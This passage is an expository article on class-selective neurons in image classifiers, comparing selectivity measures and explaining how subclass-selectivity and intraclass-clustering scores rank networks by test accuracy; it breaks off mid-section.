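# Class-selective neurons in image classifiers and what they reveal about test accuracy

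## What is a class-selective neuron, and how is selectivity measured?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "school bus". It computes the label using thousands of small units, also called neurons. A class-selective neuron responds strongly to images of one class and weakly to the rest. Networks develop these neurons in ordinary training, although the training doesn't explicitly require them. Researchers have tried to use them to work out what a network has learned and to predict how well it will classify images from outside its training set. The second use has been in dispute since 2018, partly because researchers define "selective" differently, and their measures can differ by a factor of a hundred on the same network.

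### From pixels to a label

Researchers usually study AlexNet, a 2012 network whose success with photographs helped start the modern era of the field. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, chose it because so many authors had already studied its single units, and they describe it layer by layer. The network takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a pattern of weights 11 pixels square. The network slides each filter across the image four pixels at a time and records how well each patch matches the pattern. The resulting grid of numbers is called a feature map. A filter tuned to slanted edges produces a map with high values wherever the image has slanted edges. Pooling layers shrink the maps by keeping the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and later convolutional layers run new filters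 over the maps from the layer before.

AlexNet has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected layers, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The first two, fc6 and fc7, have 4,096 units each. The last, fc8, has 1,000, one for each category in the version of ImageNet that AlexNet was trained on, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. A softmax then turns the 1,000 outputs of fc8 into probabilities, and the category with the highest probability is the network's prediction.

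In a convolutional layer, "neuron" here means a whole feature map, reduced to one number per image by taking the average or maximum over its positions. In a fully connected layer, it means a single unit. Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and process them as a sequence, need another definition. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) define a neuron as any coordinate of the middle layer of a multilayer perceptron, a small fully connected network that each transformer block contains.

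Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and applies a nonlinearity to it to get the activation. A common nonlinearity, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero, so pre-activations of −3 and −0.1 both give an activation of 0. A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, such as 0.7 of one plus 0.3 of another. A single neuron is a direction with only one nonzero weight.

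A class is a category that the network learns to predict. Some classes are superclasses, which contain narrower categories called subclasses. For example, "rose" and "tulip" are subclasses of "flower". A separate score, computed from pre-activations, measures how well a neuron distinguishes a subclass from the rest of its superclass.

Training adjusts a network's weights until its answers match the labels on a set of training images. Training accuracy is the share of those images that the network labels correctly. Test accuracy is the share it labels correctly among images not used in training, and it is the standard measure of how well a network generalises. Even a perfect training accuracy does not indicate what the test accuracy will be. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained networks on images whose labels they had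 partly or wholly shuffled. The networks still reached a training accuracy of close to 100 per cent by memorising, although shuffled labels hold no pattern that could carry over to new images. It would therefore be useful to find a sign of generalisation inside the network that could be measured without new labelled images.

The practice of studying neurons one at a time comes from physiology. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, trace it from Charles Sherrington in 1906 and Edgar Adrian in 1926 to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, whose recordings from 1959 onwards won a Nobel Prize. Single-cell recording revealed cells early in the visual pathway that respond to simple stimuli, such as lines at one angle, and cells further along that respond to much more complex ones. The extreme case is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that fires for one person or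 thing and nothing else. One candidate was a neuron in a human patient that responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, point out that the experimenters showed only about 100 images, and cite an estimate that 50 to 150 others would also have activated the cell. In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron's response to every image in the collection. Morcos and colleagues modelled their measure on selectivity indices used in neuroscience, citing examples from 1982 onwards.

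### The class selectivity index

To compute the index for one neuron, Leavitt and Morcos average its activation over the feature map for each test image, after the nonlinearity, and then average over all the images of each class. That gives one mean per class. Write μ_max for the highest of these means and μ_rest for the mean over all the other classes:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

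A neuron with a mean activation of 0.6 for its top class and 0.2 across the other classes has a selectivity index of (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5. An index of 0.5 therefore means that the average response to the top class is three times the average response to the others. A neuron with the same mean for every class scores 0, and one that is active for only one class scores 1. The index stays between 0 and 1 as long as activations cannot be negative, which the ReLU guarantees. Activations at an output layer can be negative, so the index may exceed 1 there.

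Morcos and colleagues pointed out the index's main flaw themselves: a neuron that carries a little information about every class gets a low score. In a hypothetical case with ten equally common classes, a neuron whose activation is 0.6 on every image from five classes and 0 on the rest has an index of about 0.38, even though it splits the classes cleanly in half. A neuron that fires for all the images of one class and for nothing else gets a perfect 1, though its activation carries less than half as much information about the label (0.47 bits against 1 bit). A neuron that is silent for one class and equally active for the other nine scores about 0.06. Gale and colleagues report such "selectively off" units in small networks, where silence carries no penalty and marks a class as well as activity does.

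### Other ways to measure selectivity

Mutual information avoids this flaw because it measures how many bits of information a neuron's activation gives about an image's class, however that information is spread over the classes. Morcos and colleagues computed it alongside their index and found that the two can move in opposite directions. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, lowered the class selectivity of feature maps but raised their mutual information in networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

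*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026), which deals with models for tabular data, derives a selectivity score from mutual information. It first computes the fraction of neurons that are at least as informative about a given concept as the neuron being scored. The smaller this fraction, the higher the neuron's "surprisal" for that concept. The neuron's selectivity for the concept is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the concepts on a list. The score therefore depends on the list, and a shorter list tends to raise it.

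Other measures use only the images that activate a neuron most, rather than averages. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) take a neuron's top N images, with N = 100 in their experiments, and count the number of classes, M, among them. Their index is (N − M) / (N − 1). It equals 1 if all 100 images share one label, about 0.61 if they carry 40 different labels, and 0 if no two share a label. A threshold can exclude classes that contribute little of the activation, though the published results count every class. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) adapts the method to look for neurons that respond to particular colours and colour words in CLIP, a model that links images with text.

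Precision, a simpler measure, is the fraction of a unit's most activating images that contain the same kind of object. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used it in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, where they argued that networks trained only to name scenes develop detectors for the objects in them. They showed human raters the 60 images that most activated a unit. If 50 of the 60 contained a lamp, the unit had a precision of 0.83 for lamps, and they counted any unit above 0.75 as an object detector.

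### One network, several answers

Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019), in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, applied these measures to the same set of neurons. They showed AlexNet the 721,536 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly and recorded 233 units in conv5, 2,738 in fc6 and 2,239 in fc7. They calculated precision without human raters, by taking the 100 images that activated a unit most and finding the largest share with the same label. They also added a strict measure, top-class selectivity, which is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image from any other class does. A true grandmother cell would have a top-class selectivity of 100 per cent.

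| Mean over the units of a layer | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Same index, for the second-highest class | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Precision among the top 100 images | 9.6% | 12.1% | 15.4% |
| Top-class selectivity | below 0.25% | below 0.25% | below 0.25% |

The second row suggests that a high class selectivity index does not mean a unit represents only one class, because the runner-up class scores almost as high. One unit in fc7 scores 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while the most common label among the images that activate it most is orangutan. Sparse activity explains much of this. A typical unit in these layers outputs zero for most images, so its mean over all other classes is tiny and the means for many classes far exceed it. In a constructed example, a unit that responds to one image out of a hundred in a class,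 and to nothing else, gets a perfect 1. Conversely, a unit that is highly active for all classes, but always slightly more so for one, gets 0.06 despite separating that class without error.

Precision also has a problem, because it doesn't measure how much of a class a unit responds to. Of the 60 images that most activate the unit fc6.1199, 59 are monarch butterflies, which gives a precision of 0.98. Its class selectivity index is 0.92, and it meets Zhou and colleagues' criterion for a monarch detector. But those 59 images are about 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarchs in the collection, and the unit's most common response to a monarch is zero.

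In 2020, Gale and colleagues also tested the unit at the threshold that best balances hits against false alarms, and found that more than 99 per cent of the images above it were of something else. That figure is high partly because monarchs are rare. They make up about one image in 580, so a detector that caught 90 per cent of them and let through only 8 per cent of everything else would still admit about fifty wrong images for each right one. The low hit rate among the strongest responses is better evidence against calling the unit a detector.

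Top-class selectivity can also mislead, because a single image from another class can ruin a unit's score. Units in fc8, which training assigns to one class each, average only about 5 per cent on this measure, rising to about 80 per cent after the softmax exaggerates the differences. A score below 0.25 per cent in a hidden layer therefore rules out grandmother cells but not a useful preference for a class. Gale and colleagues concede that the threshold for calling a unit an "object detector" is a matter of terminology, and that fc6.1199 does respond to features more common in monarchs than in other classes. They also checked units that another method had labelled as bus detectors in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each unit, at least 40 of the top 100 images were not buses.

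In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) made a broader comparison of 18 ways to score how well a concept describes a neuron, and reached a similar verdict on both families of measure. They either removed a random half of the correct concept's labels or doubled the number of labels by adding false ones. A good score should fall in both cases. Scores that use only the top images (the "precision" of Zhou and colleagues, which this paper calls recall) never fell when false labels were added. For example, if a neuron fires for pets, all its top images show animals, so "animal" fits them as perfectly as "pet" does. The difference in mean activation, which is the numerator of the class selectivity index, failed the other test, falling for only about 60 per cent of neurons when half the labels were removed. Correlation between activations and labels passed both tests,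 as did four other measures that account for both misses and false alarms. Most of the failures involved rare concepts, which include every ImageNet class.

### Where selective neurons lie

Class-selective neurons become more common towards the output. Morcos and colleagues found that class selectivity rises with depth in networks for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the AlexNet averages for precision rise too. Rafegas and colleagues give the most detailed account, for VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers. They report almost no class selectivity in the shallow layers, although they single out a digital-clock neuron in the second. In the third layer, about 5 per cent of neurons are quite selective. By the fifth, more than half score above 0.6, which means that fewer than 40 of the 1,000 classes appear among their top 100 images. Neurons that respond to particular colours become less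 common with depth, falling from about 40 per cent in the first layer to about 20 per cent in the deeper layers. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) describes a similar progression in vision transformers, from colours through textures to objects, even though nothing in their design imposes it.

Training requires each unit in the output layer to respond to one class, so these units are selective by construction. Leavitt and Morcos therefore exclude the output layer from their analyses.

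The steepness of the rise in selectivity with depth may depend partly on the measure used. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, compared four measures of face selectivity on one VGG-16 network. A ratio index, of the same family as the class selectivity index, classified up to 20 per cent of units as face-selective. The other three, which account for how much responses vary from image to image, classified at most 3 per cent that way, and only the ratio index rose clearly with depth. The trend for classes is probably real, because this comparison covers only one network and one category, and the label counts of Rafegas and colleagues also rise with depth without using a ratio of means. The trend describes fully trained networks, however, and selectivity changes during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity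 in the early and middle layers jumps during the first few passes through the training data, then falls and settles at a different level in each layer.

Most of these measurements come from networks that are small by present standards. Dravid and colleagues studied vision models of up to 5 billion parameters, separating neurons that have a close match in an independently trained model from those that do not. In the OpenCLIP family, the share of neurons that respond to a single coherent visual feature grows with model size among matched neurons and shrinks among unmatched ones. Matched neurons also become a smaller fraction of the total as models grow, so an average over all the neurons of a large model combines two groups with opposite trends. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, judged each neuron from its top 20 images. The result therefore applies only to the strongest responses, where AlexNet's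 monarch unit also looked almost perfect.

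## Can the neurons most selective for each subclass rank networks by test accuracy?

The neurons most selective for each subclass can rank small image classifiers by test accuracy fairly reliably. In *Intraclass clustering*, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2021) trained more than 500 networks and scored each one by how well its most selective neurons separated subclasses that shared a training label. Networks with higher scores tended to have higher test accuracy. When two networks differed in a single training setting, the more accurate one had the higher score about 86 per cent of the time, averaged over eight such settings. Computing the score takes only training images, with no new labelled photographs. The score ranks networks but does not predict their accuracy.

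### Clusters inside a class

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks with millions of weights can memorise shuffled labels, so their size doesn't stop them from learning a useless solution. Something in ordinary training must favour solutions that work on new images, and researchers call any such influence regularisation. Some forms are deliberate, such as a penalty on large weights, but networks often generalise well without them, which suggests there are also implicit forms that nobody designed.

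Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer hypothesize that networks learn to distinguish groups of similar images within a class, which they call intraclass clustering, and that this improves accuracy on new images. Photographs labelled "flower", for example, include roses and sunflowers, but training doesn't explicitly require a network to tell them apart. In *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work, Carbonnelle (2022) points out that a classifier draws different boundaries depending on whether it treats a set of images as one cluster or two. If it merges two separate clusters, it may also assign the space between them to the same class, even though images of another class can lie there.

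Later experiments support the first half of the hypothesis. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane and dog", and trained a network on the five labels. By the end of training, the images in each pair had converged almost to a point in the network's last hidden layer, but each of these tight clusters still contained two smaller ones. A clustering method recovered the smaller clusters, and a simple classifier trained on the recovered labels reached 93 per cent accuracy on the original ten-class test set. This is nearly the accuracy the same architecture reaches when trained on all ten labels.

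However, the result is weaker when the subclasses in a class are related, unlike dogs and aeroplanes. Nguyen and Kornblith (2023), in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, trained networks on 13 superclasses drawn from ImageNet, each with four subclasses. The clusters they found within each natural superclass matched the true subclasses only weakly, but the match improved greatly when they reassigned subclasses to superclasses at random. They suggest that related subclasses share visual features that are enough to predict their common label, whereas the network has to learn each subclass separately when they are grouped at random.

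*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) makes a similar point mathematically. In its simplified model of images, a feature common to the whole class appears several times more often than the feature of any one subclass. A network trained on the coarse labels learns the common feature well but can barely detect the subclass features. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer used mostly natural superclasses, so we would expect faint clusters in their networks. A ranking can still work if the clusters are less faint in the networks that generalise better.

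### Scoring neurons for subclasses

Their main dataset is CIFAR-100, which contains 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of five classes each. The "flower" superclass, for example, consists of orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. They trained networks on the 20 superclass labels alone, so a network learned to classify roses as "flower" without receiving the label "rose". They used the 100 finer labels only after training, to score the neurons.

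The first measure, c1, starts with one number per neuron per training image. For a convolutional neuron, this is the largest pre-activation anywhere in its feature map, an operation called global max pooling. It records how strongly the neuron's pattern appears at its best match, wherever in the picture that is. They then compare the neuron's values on one subclass with its values on the rest of the superclass:

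subclass selectivity = (μ_sub − μ_rest) / (σ_sub + σ_rest)

Here μ_sub and σ_sub are the mean and standard deviation over the subclass, and μ_rest and σ_rest are those over the other four subclasses together.

Suppose a neuron has a mean of 2.0 on roses and 0.5 on other flowers, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each. Its selectivity for roses is 1.5 / 1.0 = 1.5. A second neuron has means of 3.0 and 1.0, a larger gap, but its standard deviations are both 2.0, so it scores only 2.0 / 4.0 = 0.5. Its values for roses and other flowers overlap too much to be useful. A third neuron has means of 1.0 and 0.1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.4, so it scores 0.9 / 0.9 = 1.0.

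If both sets of values follow a bell curve, the score can be converted to error rates. At a score of 1.0, a single balanced threshold correctly identifies 84 per cent of the roses and mistakes 16 per cent of the other flowers for roses. At 0.5, the figures are 69 and 31 per cent. The class selectivity index can't be converted this way because it uses only the means.

Most neurons are not selective for roses, so c1 averages only the values of the k most selective neurons for each subclass, chosen from all the layers together. With k = 2, the three neurons above give roses a score of (1.5 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.25. The published results use k = 30, which Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer call a fairly arbitrary choice, in networks with 960 to 2,880 neurons.

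The last step is to take the median over subclasses. If the other four flowers scored 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the median of the five would be 0.6, but the roses' high score would raise the mean to 0.69. The real calculation uses all 100 subclasses. The median predicted accuracy slightly better than the mean did, probably because a few subclasses have exceptionally high scores.

A neuron can score high for roses without being a rose detector, because the score compares roses only with the rest of their superclass. Responding just as strongly to fire engines doesn't lower the score. A neuron that responds less to roses than to the rest of the superclass gets a negative score and is left out of the top k, even if its low response identifies roses perfectly.

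### Measures without subclass labels, and measures of whole layers

Few datasets have subclass labels, so Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer also devised c3, a measure that doesn't need them. For each neuron and class, they divide the standard deviation of the neuron's pre-activations within the class by the standard deviation over the whole training set. A high ratio means that the neuron's pre-activations vary a lot among images with the same label. To get c3, they average the ratios of the top k neurons for each class, then average the results over the classes.

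A neuron's values can vary more within one class than over the whole dataset. Suppose that flowers make up 5 per cent of the images, and that a neuron's value is 4 for half of the flowers and 0 for every other image. Its standard deviation is 2 among flowers and about 0.62 over the whole dataset, a ratio of 3.2. One neuron from their networks has a ratio of 2.47.

If the neuron's value were 4 for every flower and 0 for everything else, the ratio would be zero, but the neuron would score a perfect 1 on the class selectivity index. Neurons that score highly on c3 are therefore selective in a different sense from the class-selective neurons of Morcos and colleagues, because they distinguish between images of the same class. However, any variation within a class raises c3, including variation in lighting or background that corresponds to no meaningful group.

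Two further measures apply the same ideas to whole layers. The c2 measure uses the silhouette score, a standard clustering statistic that is high when an image lies closer to images of its own subclass than to the rest of the superclass. The c4 measure compares the spread of distances between pairs of images within a class with the spread over the dataset. Both measures average over the five highest-scoring layers in the residual networks and use only the highest-scoring layer in the VGG networks.

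### The networks

The experiment needed many networks that fit their training data equally well but differed in test accuracy. To get them, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer varied eight hyperparameters, the settings that a person chooses before training begins:

- the learning rate, which scales each change to the weights (0.01, 0.1 or 0.32);
- the batch size, the number of images behind each change (100 or 300);
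- the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into changes (SGD or Adam, with learning rates a hundred times smaller for Adam);
- weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step (on or off);
- dropout, which switches off a random share of neurons during training (0, 20 or 40 per cent);
- data augmentation, which shifts and mirrors the training images (on or off);
- width, the number of neurons per layer (standard or 1.5 times as many);
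- depth, the number of layers (standard or about 1.5 times as many).

They used weight decay only with a learning rate of 0.1, never combined dropout with data augmentation, and made no network both wider and deeper than standard, which left 192 configurations. They trained Wide ResNets (a type of residual network) with 18 or 26 layers in all 192 configurations on the CIFAR-100 superclasses, and again on the 100 ordinary classes. On CIFAR-10 they used variants of VGG with 9 or 13 layers. These failed to fit the training data at 40 per cent dropout, which left 144 configurations for CIFAR-10 and 528 networks in total.

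Nearly all the networks reached about 100 per cent training accuracy, so it could not be used to distinguish the good networks from the bad. Because c1 and c2 both need subclass labels, all four measures were computed for the superclass networks, but only c3 and c4 for the rest.

### Counting pairs

They judged the measures with a method from *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, in which Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained over 10,000 convolutional networks to compare some 40 possible signs of generalisation. The method builds on the Kendall coefficient, which compares two rankings by counting pairs. A pair of networks is in the right order if the one with the higher score also has the higher test accuracy. Ten networks make 45 pairs, so if 38 are in the right order and 7 are in the wrong order, the coefficient is (38 − 7) / 45 = 0.69. Without ties, then,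 a coefficient of 0.69 means about 84 per cent of pairs are in the right order. Random guessing gives 0 on average, with half the pairs in the right order.

A measure can get a fairly good Kendall coefficient just by tracking a setting the experimenter chose, such as network depth. Jiang and colleagues describe a hypothetical measure that depends only on depth and orders networks of equal depth at random. In their collection, where depth affected accuracy, this measure would score 0.362 without giving any information about the networks beyond their depth.

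Their remedy, the granulated Kendall coefficient, compares only networks that differ in exactly one hyperparameter. The value for depth, for example, is the average result over all pairs of networks that differ only in depth. The coefficient is the average of these values over all hyperparameters, with equal weight for each. The depth-only measure's score falls to 0.11 because it ranks networks correctly only when they differ in depth.

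Jiang and colleagues describe the granulated coefficient as only a small step towards establishing causes. It can also make a measure look more useful than it is, because it never compares networks that differ in several ways at once, such as a deep network trained with Adam and a shallow one trained with SGD. Someone choosing between two networks in practice may face such a pair. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's scatter plots include all the networks together and show a clear upward trend for every measure, but they don't give a formula for converting a score into an accuracy. Establishing that a c1 of 0.6 corresponds to 75 per cent accuracy would require calibration against other networks of known accuracy, and nothing suggests that the calibration would carry over to a new dataset.

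### How well the measures rank networks

For comparison, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer used sharpness, the most successful family of measures in the study by Jiang and colleagues. A network is sharp if small changes to its weights badly worsen its performance on the training images, and flat if it tolerates larger ones. Flat networks tend to generalise better. Some sharpness measures are based on random changes to the weights, and others on the most damaging change. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer tested both types, each in an original and a modified version. The table lists granulated coefficients for the networks trained on CIFAR-100 superclasses, and its sharpness results are for the original versions.

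| Hyperparameter varied | c1 | c3 | Sharpness, random shifts | Sharpness, worst shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Batch size | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Weight decay | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Optimiser | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Dropout | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Data augmentation | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.58 | 0.08 |
| Width | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.67 | −0.03 |
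| Depth | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.61 | −0.09 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

The layer measures average 0.70 for c2 and 0.73 for c4, about the same as the neuron measures. A short list of neurons therefore predicts accuracy roughly as well as the geometry of whole layers. On the ordinary CIFAR-100 classes, c3 reaches 0.82, while the four sharpness measures range from 0.33 to 0.48. With VGG networks on CIFAR-10, c3 reaches 0.84 and the sharpness measures range from 0.40 to 0.68. On the one set of networks where both c1 and c3 are available, c3 does slightly better, even though it uses no subclass labels.

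Of the 96 pairs of networks that differ only in batch size, c1 orders 63 correctly, which corresponds to its low coefficient of 0.31. For weight decay, it orders 33 of 48 pairs correctly, a coefficient of 0.38. Both results are better than chance, but c1 is too unreliable for choosing a batch size, particularly when the worst-shift version of sharpness orders about 97 per cent of the same pairs correctly. Chance may explain some of the errors, because there is only one network per configuration and retraining could easily reverse the order of two networks with nearly equal accuracy.

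The lead over sharpness also depends heavily on two of the eight hyperparameters. Sharpness does badly on data augmentation, which Jiang and colleagues had not varied, and mostly does badly on dropout. Without those two, the average for c1 on the superclass networks falls to 0.62, against 0.60 for the random-shift version of sharpness. The lead of c3 is more robust. Over the remaining six hyperparameters, c3 beats the best sharpness measure by 0.07 or 0.08 on each of the three sets of networks, though this is much smaller than the gap between the overall averages.

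The coefficients for width and depth also need some caution, because a wider or deeper network has more neurons to draw its top 30 from. The highest values in a larger pool tend to be higher even if the typical neuron is no more selective. This could raise the scores of larger networks, which also tend to be more accurate. Pool size cannot explain the results for dropout or data augmentation, which don't change the number of neurons.

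### The Rocket and Ray neurons

To see what c1 was measuring, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer examined one of their better superclass networks, with a test accuracy of 82.31 per cent. They found the most selective neuron for each of the 100 subclasses and ranked the subclasses by that neuron's score, which put "rocket" first. They then traced how the rocket neuron's pre-activations changed during training. At first, its pre-activations for rockets were mixed in with those for the rest of the superclass, but they gradually separated. The neuron developed as if it had been trained to recognise rockets, although the network never received that label.

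The subclass "ray", the fish, had the median score, so its neuron is more typical than the Rocket neuron. It showed the same separation, but more weakly. The effect was strongest for rockets, and very few subclasses came close. The contents of the superclasses may explain part of the difference. CIFAR-100 groups rockets with lawn mowers, streetcars, tanks and tractors, which look nothing like them, while rays share a superclass with flatfish, sharks and other fish. This fits Nguyen and Kornblith's finding that networks separate subclasses more clearly when the subclasses have less in common.

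Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer followed three residual networks through training and found that the gap in clustering measures between those that generalised well and those that did not arose mainly in the early phase. The measures rose whenever training accuracy rose, first in the opening epochs (passes through the training images) and again around epoch 150, when the learning rate dropped. If the pattern held more widely, researchers could discard poor configurations long before training finished, but three networks are too few to rely on.

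All four measures also tend to rise with depth, as class selectivity does. But in the layer just before the output, c3 and c4 drop sharply, probably because the network pulls the images of each class together for the final decision. The two measures based on subclass labels don't drop in the same way, since they compare images only within a superclass. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' later finding that, in the same part of the network, each class shrinks towards a point but keeps its inner structure.

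### Does clustering cause better generalisation?

A measure can rank networks correctly without reflecting what makes them accurate. In the thesis, Carbonnelle acknowledges that the case for a causal role rested on correlations and informal arguments, and adds two kinds of evidence.

A fifth measure, c0, uses only the network's outputs. It gradually blends one training image into another from the same superclass and records how far the predicted probability of that superclass drops along the way. A large drop suggests that the network has placed the two images in separate clusters. The measure compares the drops between images of the same subclass with those between images of different subclasses. Its granulated coefficient is 0.48, about the same as that of the best sharpness measure on those networks and well below c1's 0.71. Clustering can therefore be detected from a network's outputs,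 but the neurons give a clearer signal.

The second uses artificial data with known clusters to look for a mechanism. Each example is a list of 500 numbers. Each of the 30 clusters has its own five positions where the value is 1, and the value is 0 everywhere else. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 is then added to every number. Fifteen clusters form one class and fifteen the other. A network with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons reached a test accuracy of 96.1 per cent.

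Carbonnelle tracked 50 of the hidden neurons and examined the ten with the most influence on the output. In each, training raised the average pre-activation of the clusters that already activated the neuron most and lowered that of other clusters from the same class. Carbonnelle calls this a "winner-take-most" mechanism. Some neurons ended up separating clusters of the same class more strongly than the two classes. The same thing happened in a network trained to distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9.

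In the proposed explanation, difficult examples contain noise that makes them resemble the opposite class. Once the network classifies the easy examples correctly, the difficult ones account for most of the remaining error and start to move the weights in the opposite direction. A ReLU neuron learns only from examples that activate it, so a cluster that activates it often can counteract this change. If a cluster rarely activates the neuron, the neuron's response to it weakens, and the network has to classify it using other neurons, which may have responded to it more strongly at the start of training.

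When Carbonnelle removed the ReLU, cut the hidden layer to one neuron or reduced the noise in the training data, the mechanism disappeared and accuracy fell to between 80 and 84 per cent. Simple arithmetic accounts for figures of that size. A rule that adds up all 75 positions belonging to one class and subtracts the 75 belonging to the other has a signal of 5 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × √150, or about 4.9, so it is right about 85 per cent of the time. A neuron that adds up only the five positions of a single cluster has the same signal, but its noise has a standard deviation of about 0.9. On these data, separating the clusters improves accuracy because it excludes noise from the other clusters' positions.

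Some of the hyperparameters from the main study had similar effects here. Cutting the learning rate by a factor of 27 in a network with five hidden layers left the neurons in its early layers almost unchanged and lowered its accuracy from 97.7 to 84.1 per cent. With only a tenth of the training data, randomly blanking half of each input separated the clusters more strongly and raised accuracy from 81.0 to 88.6 per cent. Carbonnelle designed the data for these experiments to form neat clusters, so the results show that clustering can help a network generalise, but not how much it contributes in a Wide ResNet trained on photographs.

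If separating subclasses helps with real images, training a network to name them might help even more. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, tested this by training some networks on coarse labels and others on fine labels, then comparing them on the coarse task. To get coarse predictions from the networks trained on fine labels, they added up the probabilities of the fine classes within each coarse class. They also showed that the error minimised in fine training is the coarse error plus a term for confusions within a coarse class, so training on fine labels explicitly encourages intraclass clustering.

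In small networks, fine labels usually helped when training images were scarce relative to the number of weights, and hurt when images were plentiful. The grouping also mattered. A small network trained on fine labels never beat its coarse-trained counterpart when CIFAR-10 images were sorted into animals and vehicles, but it consistently did when the grouping mixed unlike things. Pirovano and colleagues explain that telling cats from dogs requires boundaries that are irrelevant to telling animals from vehicles.

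This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which better separation of subclasses always means better generalisation. The benefit should be smallest for natural superclasses like those of CIFAR-100. The result does not refute Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, because forcing a small network to separate every subclass is different from letting a large one separate subclasses where doing so is useful. Most of the networks that Pirovano and colleagues trained had a single hidden layer of 10 to 60 neurons. In AlexNet, which has far more weights per training image, the effect of fine labels followed a different pattern that they have yet to explain.

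## How many neurons are needed?

The number depends on the purpose. One neuron per subclass is almost enough to rank a set of similar networks by test accuracy. An ordinary network usually needs a few dozen neurons to recognise a class, although researchers have trained networks that need only five. Explaining a layer's accuracy requires counting across the whole layer, because each neuron indicates only a few classes and each class relies on dozens of neurons.

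### Ranking networks

The measures c1, based on subclass selectivity, and c3, based on variation within a class, average over the k highest-scoring neurons. The main results use k = 30, but Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer also tried other values. With one neuron per subclass, c1 had a Kendall coefficient of 0.69 on the CIFAR-100 superclass networks, just below the 0.71 with 30. With one neuron per class, c3 had a coefficient of 0.78 on the CIFAR-10 VGG networks, compared with 0.84 for 30. For residual networks trained on CIFAR-100, the coefficient for c3 stayed above 0.7 for every k from 1 to 900.

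k is the number of neurons per class or subclass, so the totals are larger. With k = 1, c1 uses up to 100 of a network's 1,920 to 2,880 neurons, or 3 to 5 per cent, and fewer if one neuron is the best for two subclasses. On CIFAR-10, c3 uses up to 10 of 960 to 1,440 neurons, or at most 1 per cent. With k = 30, c1 makes 3,000 selections, which is more than the number of neurons in any of these networks. The evidence that a few neurons are enough therefore comes only from the tests with small k, not from the main result for c1.

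Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer conclude that individual neurons play a crucial part in separating clusters. They also point out that the coefficients fall steadily once k passes a certain value, which suggests that only part of the network produces each cluster. The results for c3 also allow a more modest interpretation. At k = 900, the measure averages over 47 per cent of the neurons in the smallest residual networks and still ranks them well. The information may be spread across many neurons, and the top neuron may be just a convenient sample of it. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

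A small k doesn't reduce the work of measurement, because finding the best neurons means scoring all of them with labelled images. For c1, this takes at least 192,000 scores per network (1,920 neurons times 100 subclasses), only 100 of which are used when k = 1. The search has to be repeated for each network, since the best rose neuron in one network has no fixed counterpart in the next.

### The advantage of a larger pool

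Wider and deeper networks have an advantage in this ranking because they have more neurons from which to choose the best. Similarly, one roll of a die averages 3.5, while the highest of ten rolls averages 5.8.

The standard residual network in the study has 1,920 neurons, and making it 1.5 times wider or deeper gives it 2,880. If the neurons' scores for a subclass follow the same bell curve in both networks, the top score averages 3.42 standard deviations above the mean in the smaller network and 3.53 in the larger one. Averaging the top 30 scores doesn't narrow this gap, as the figures become 2.51 and 2.65.

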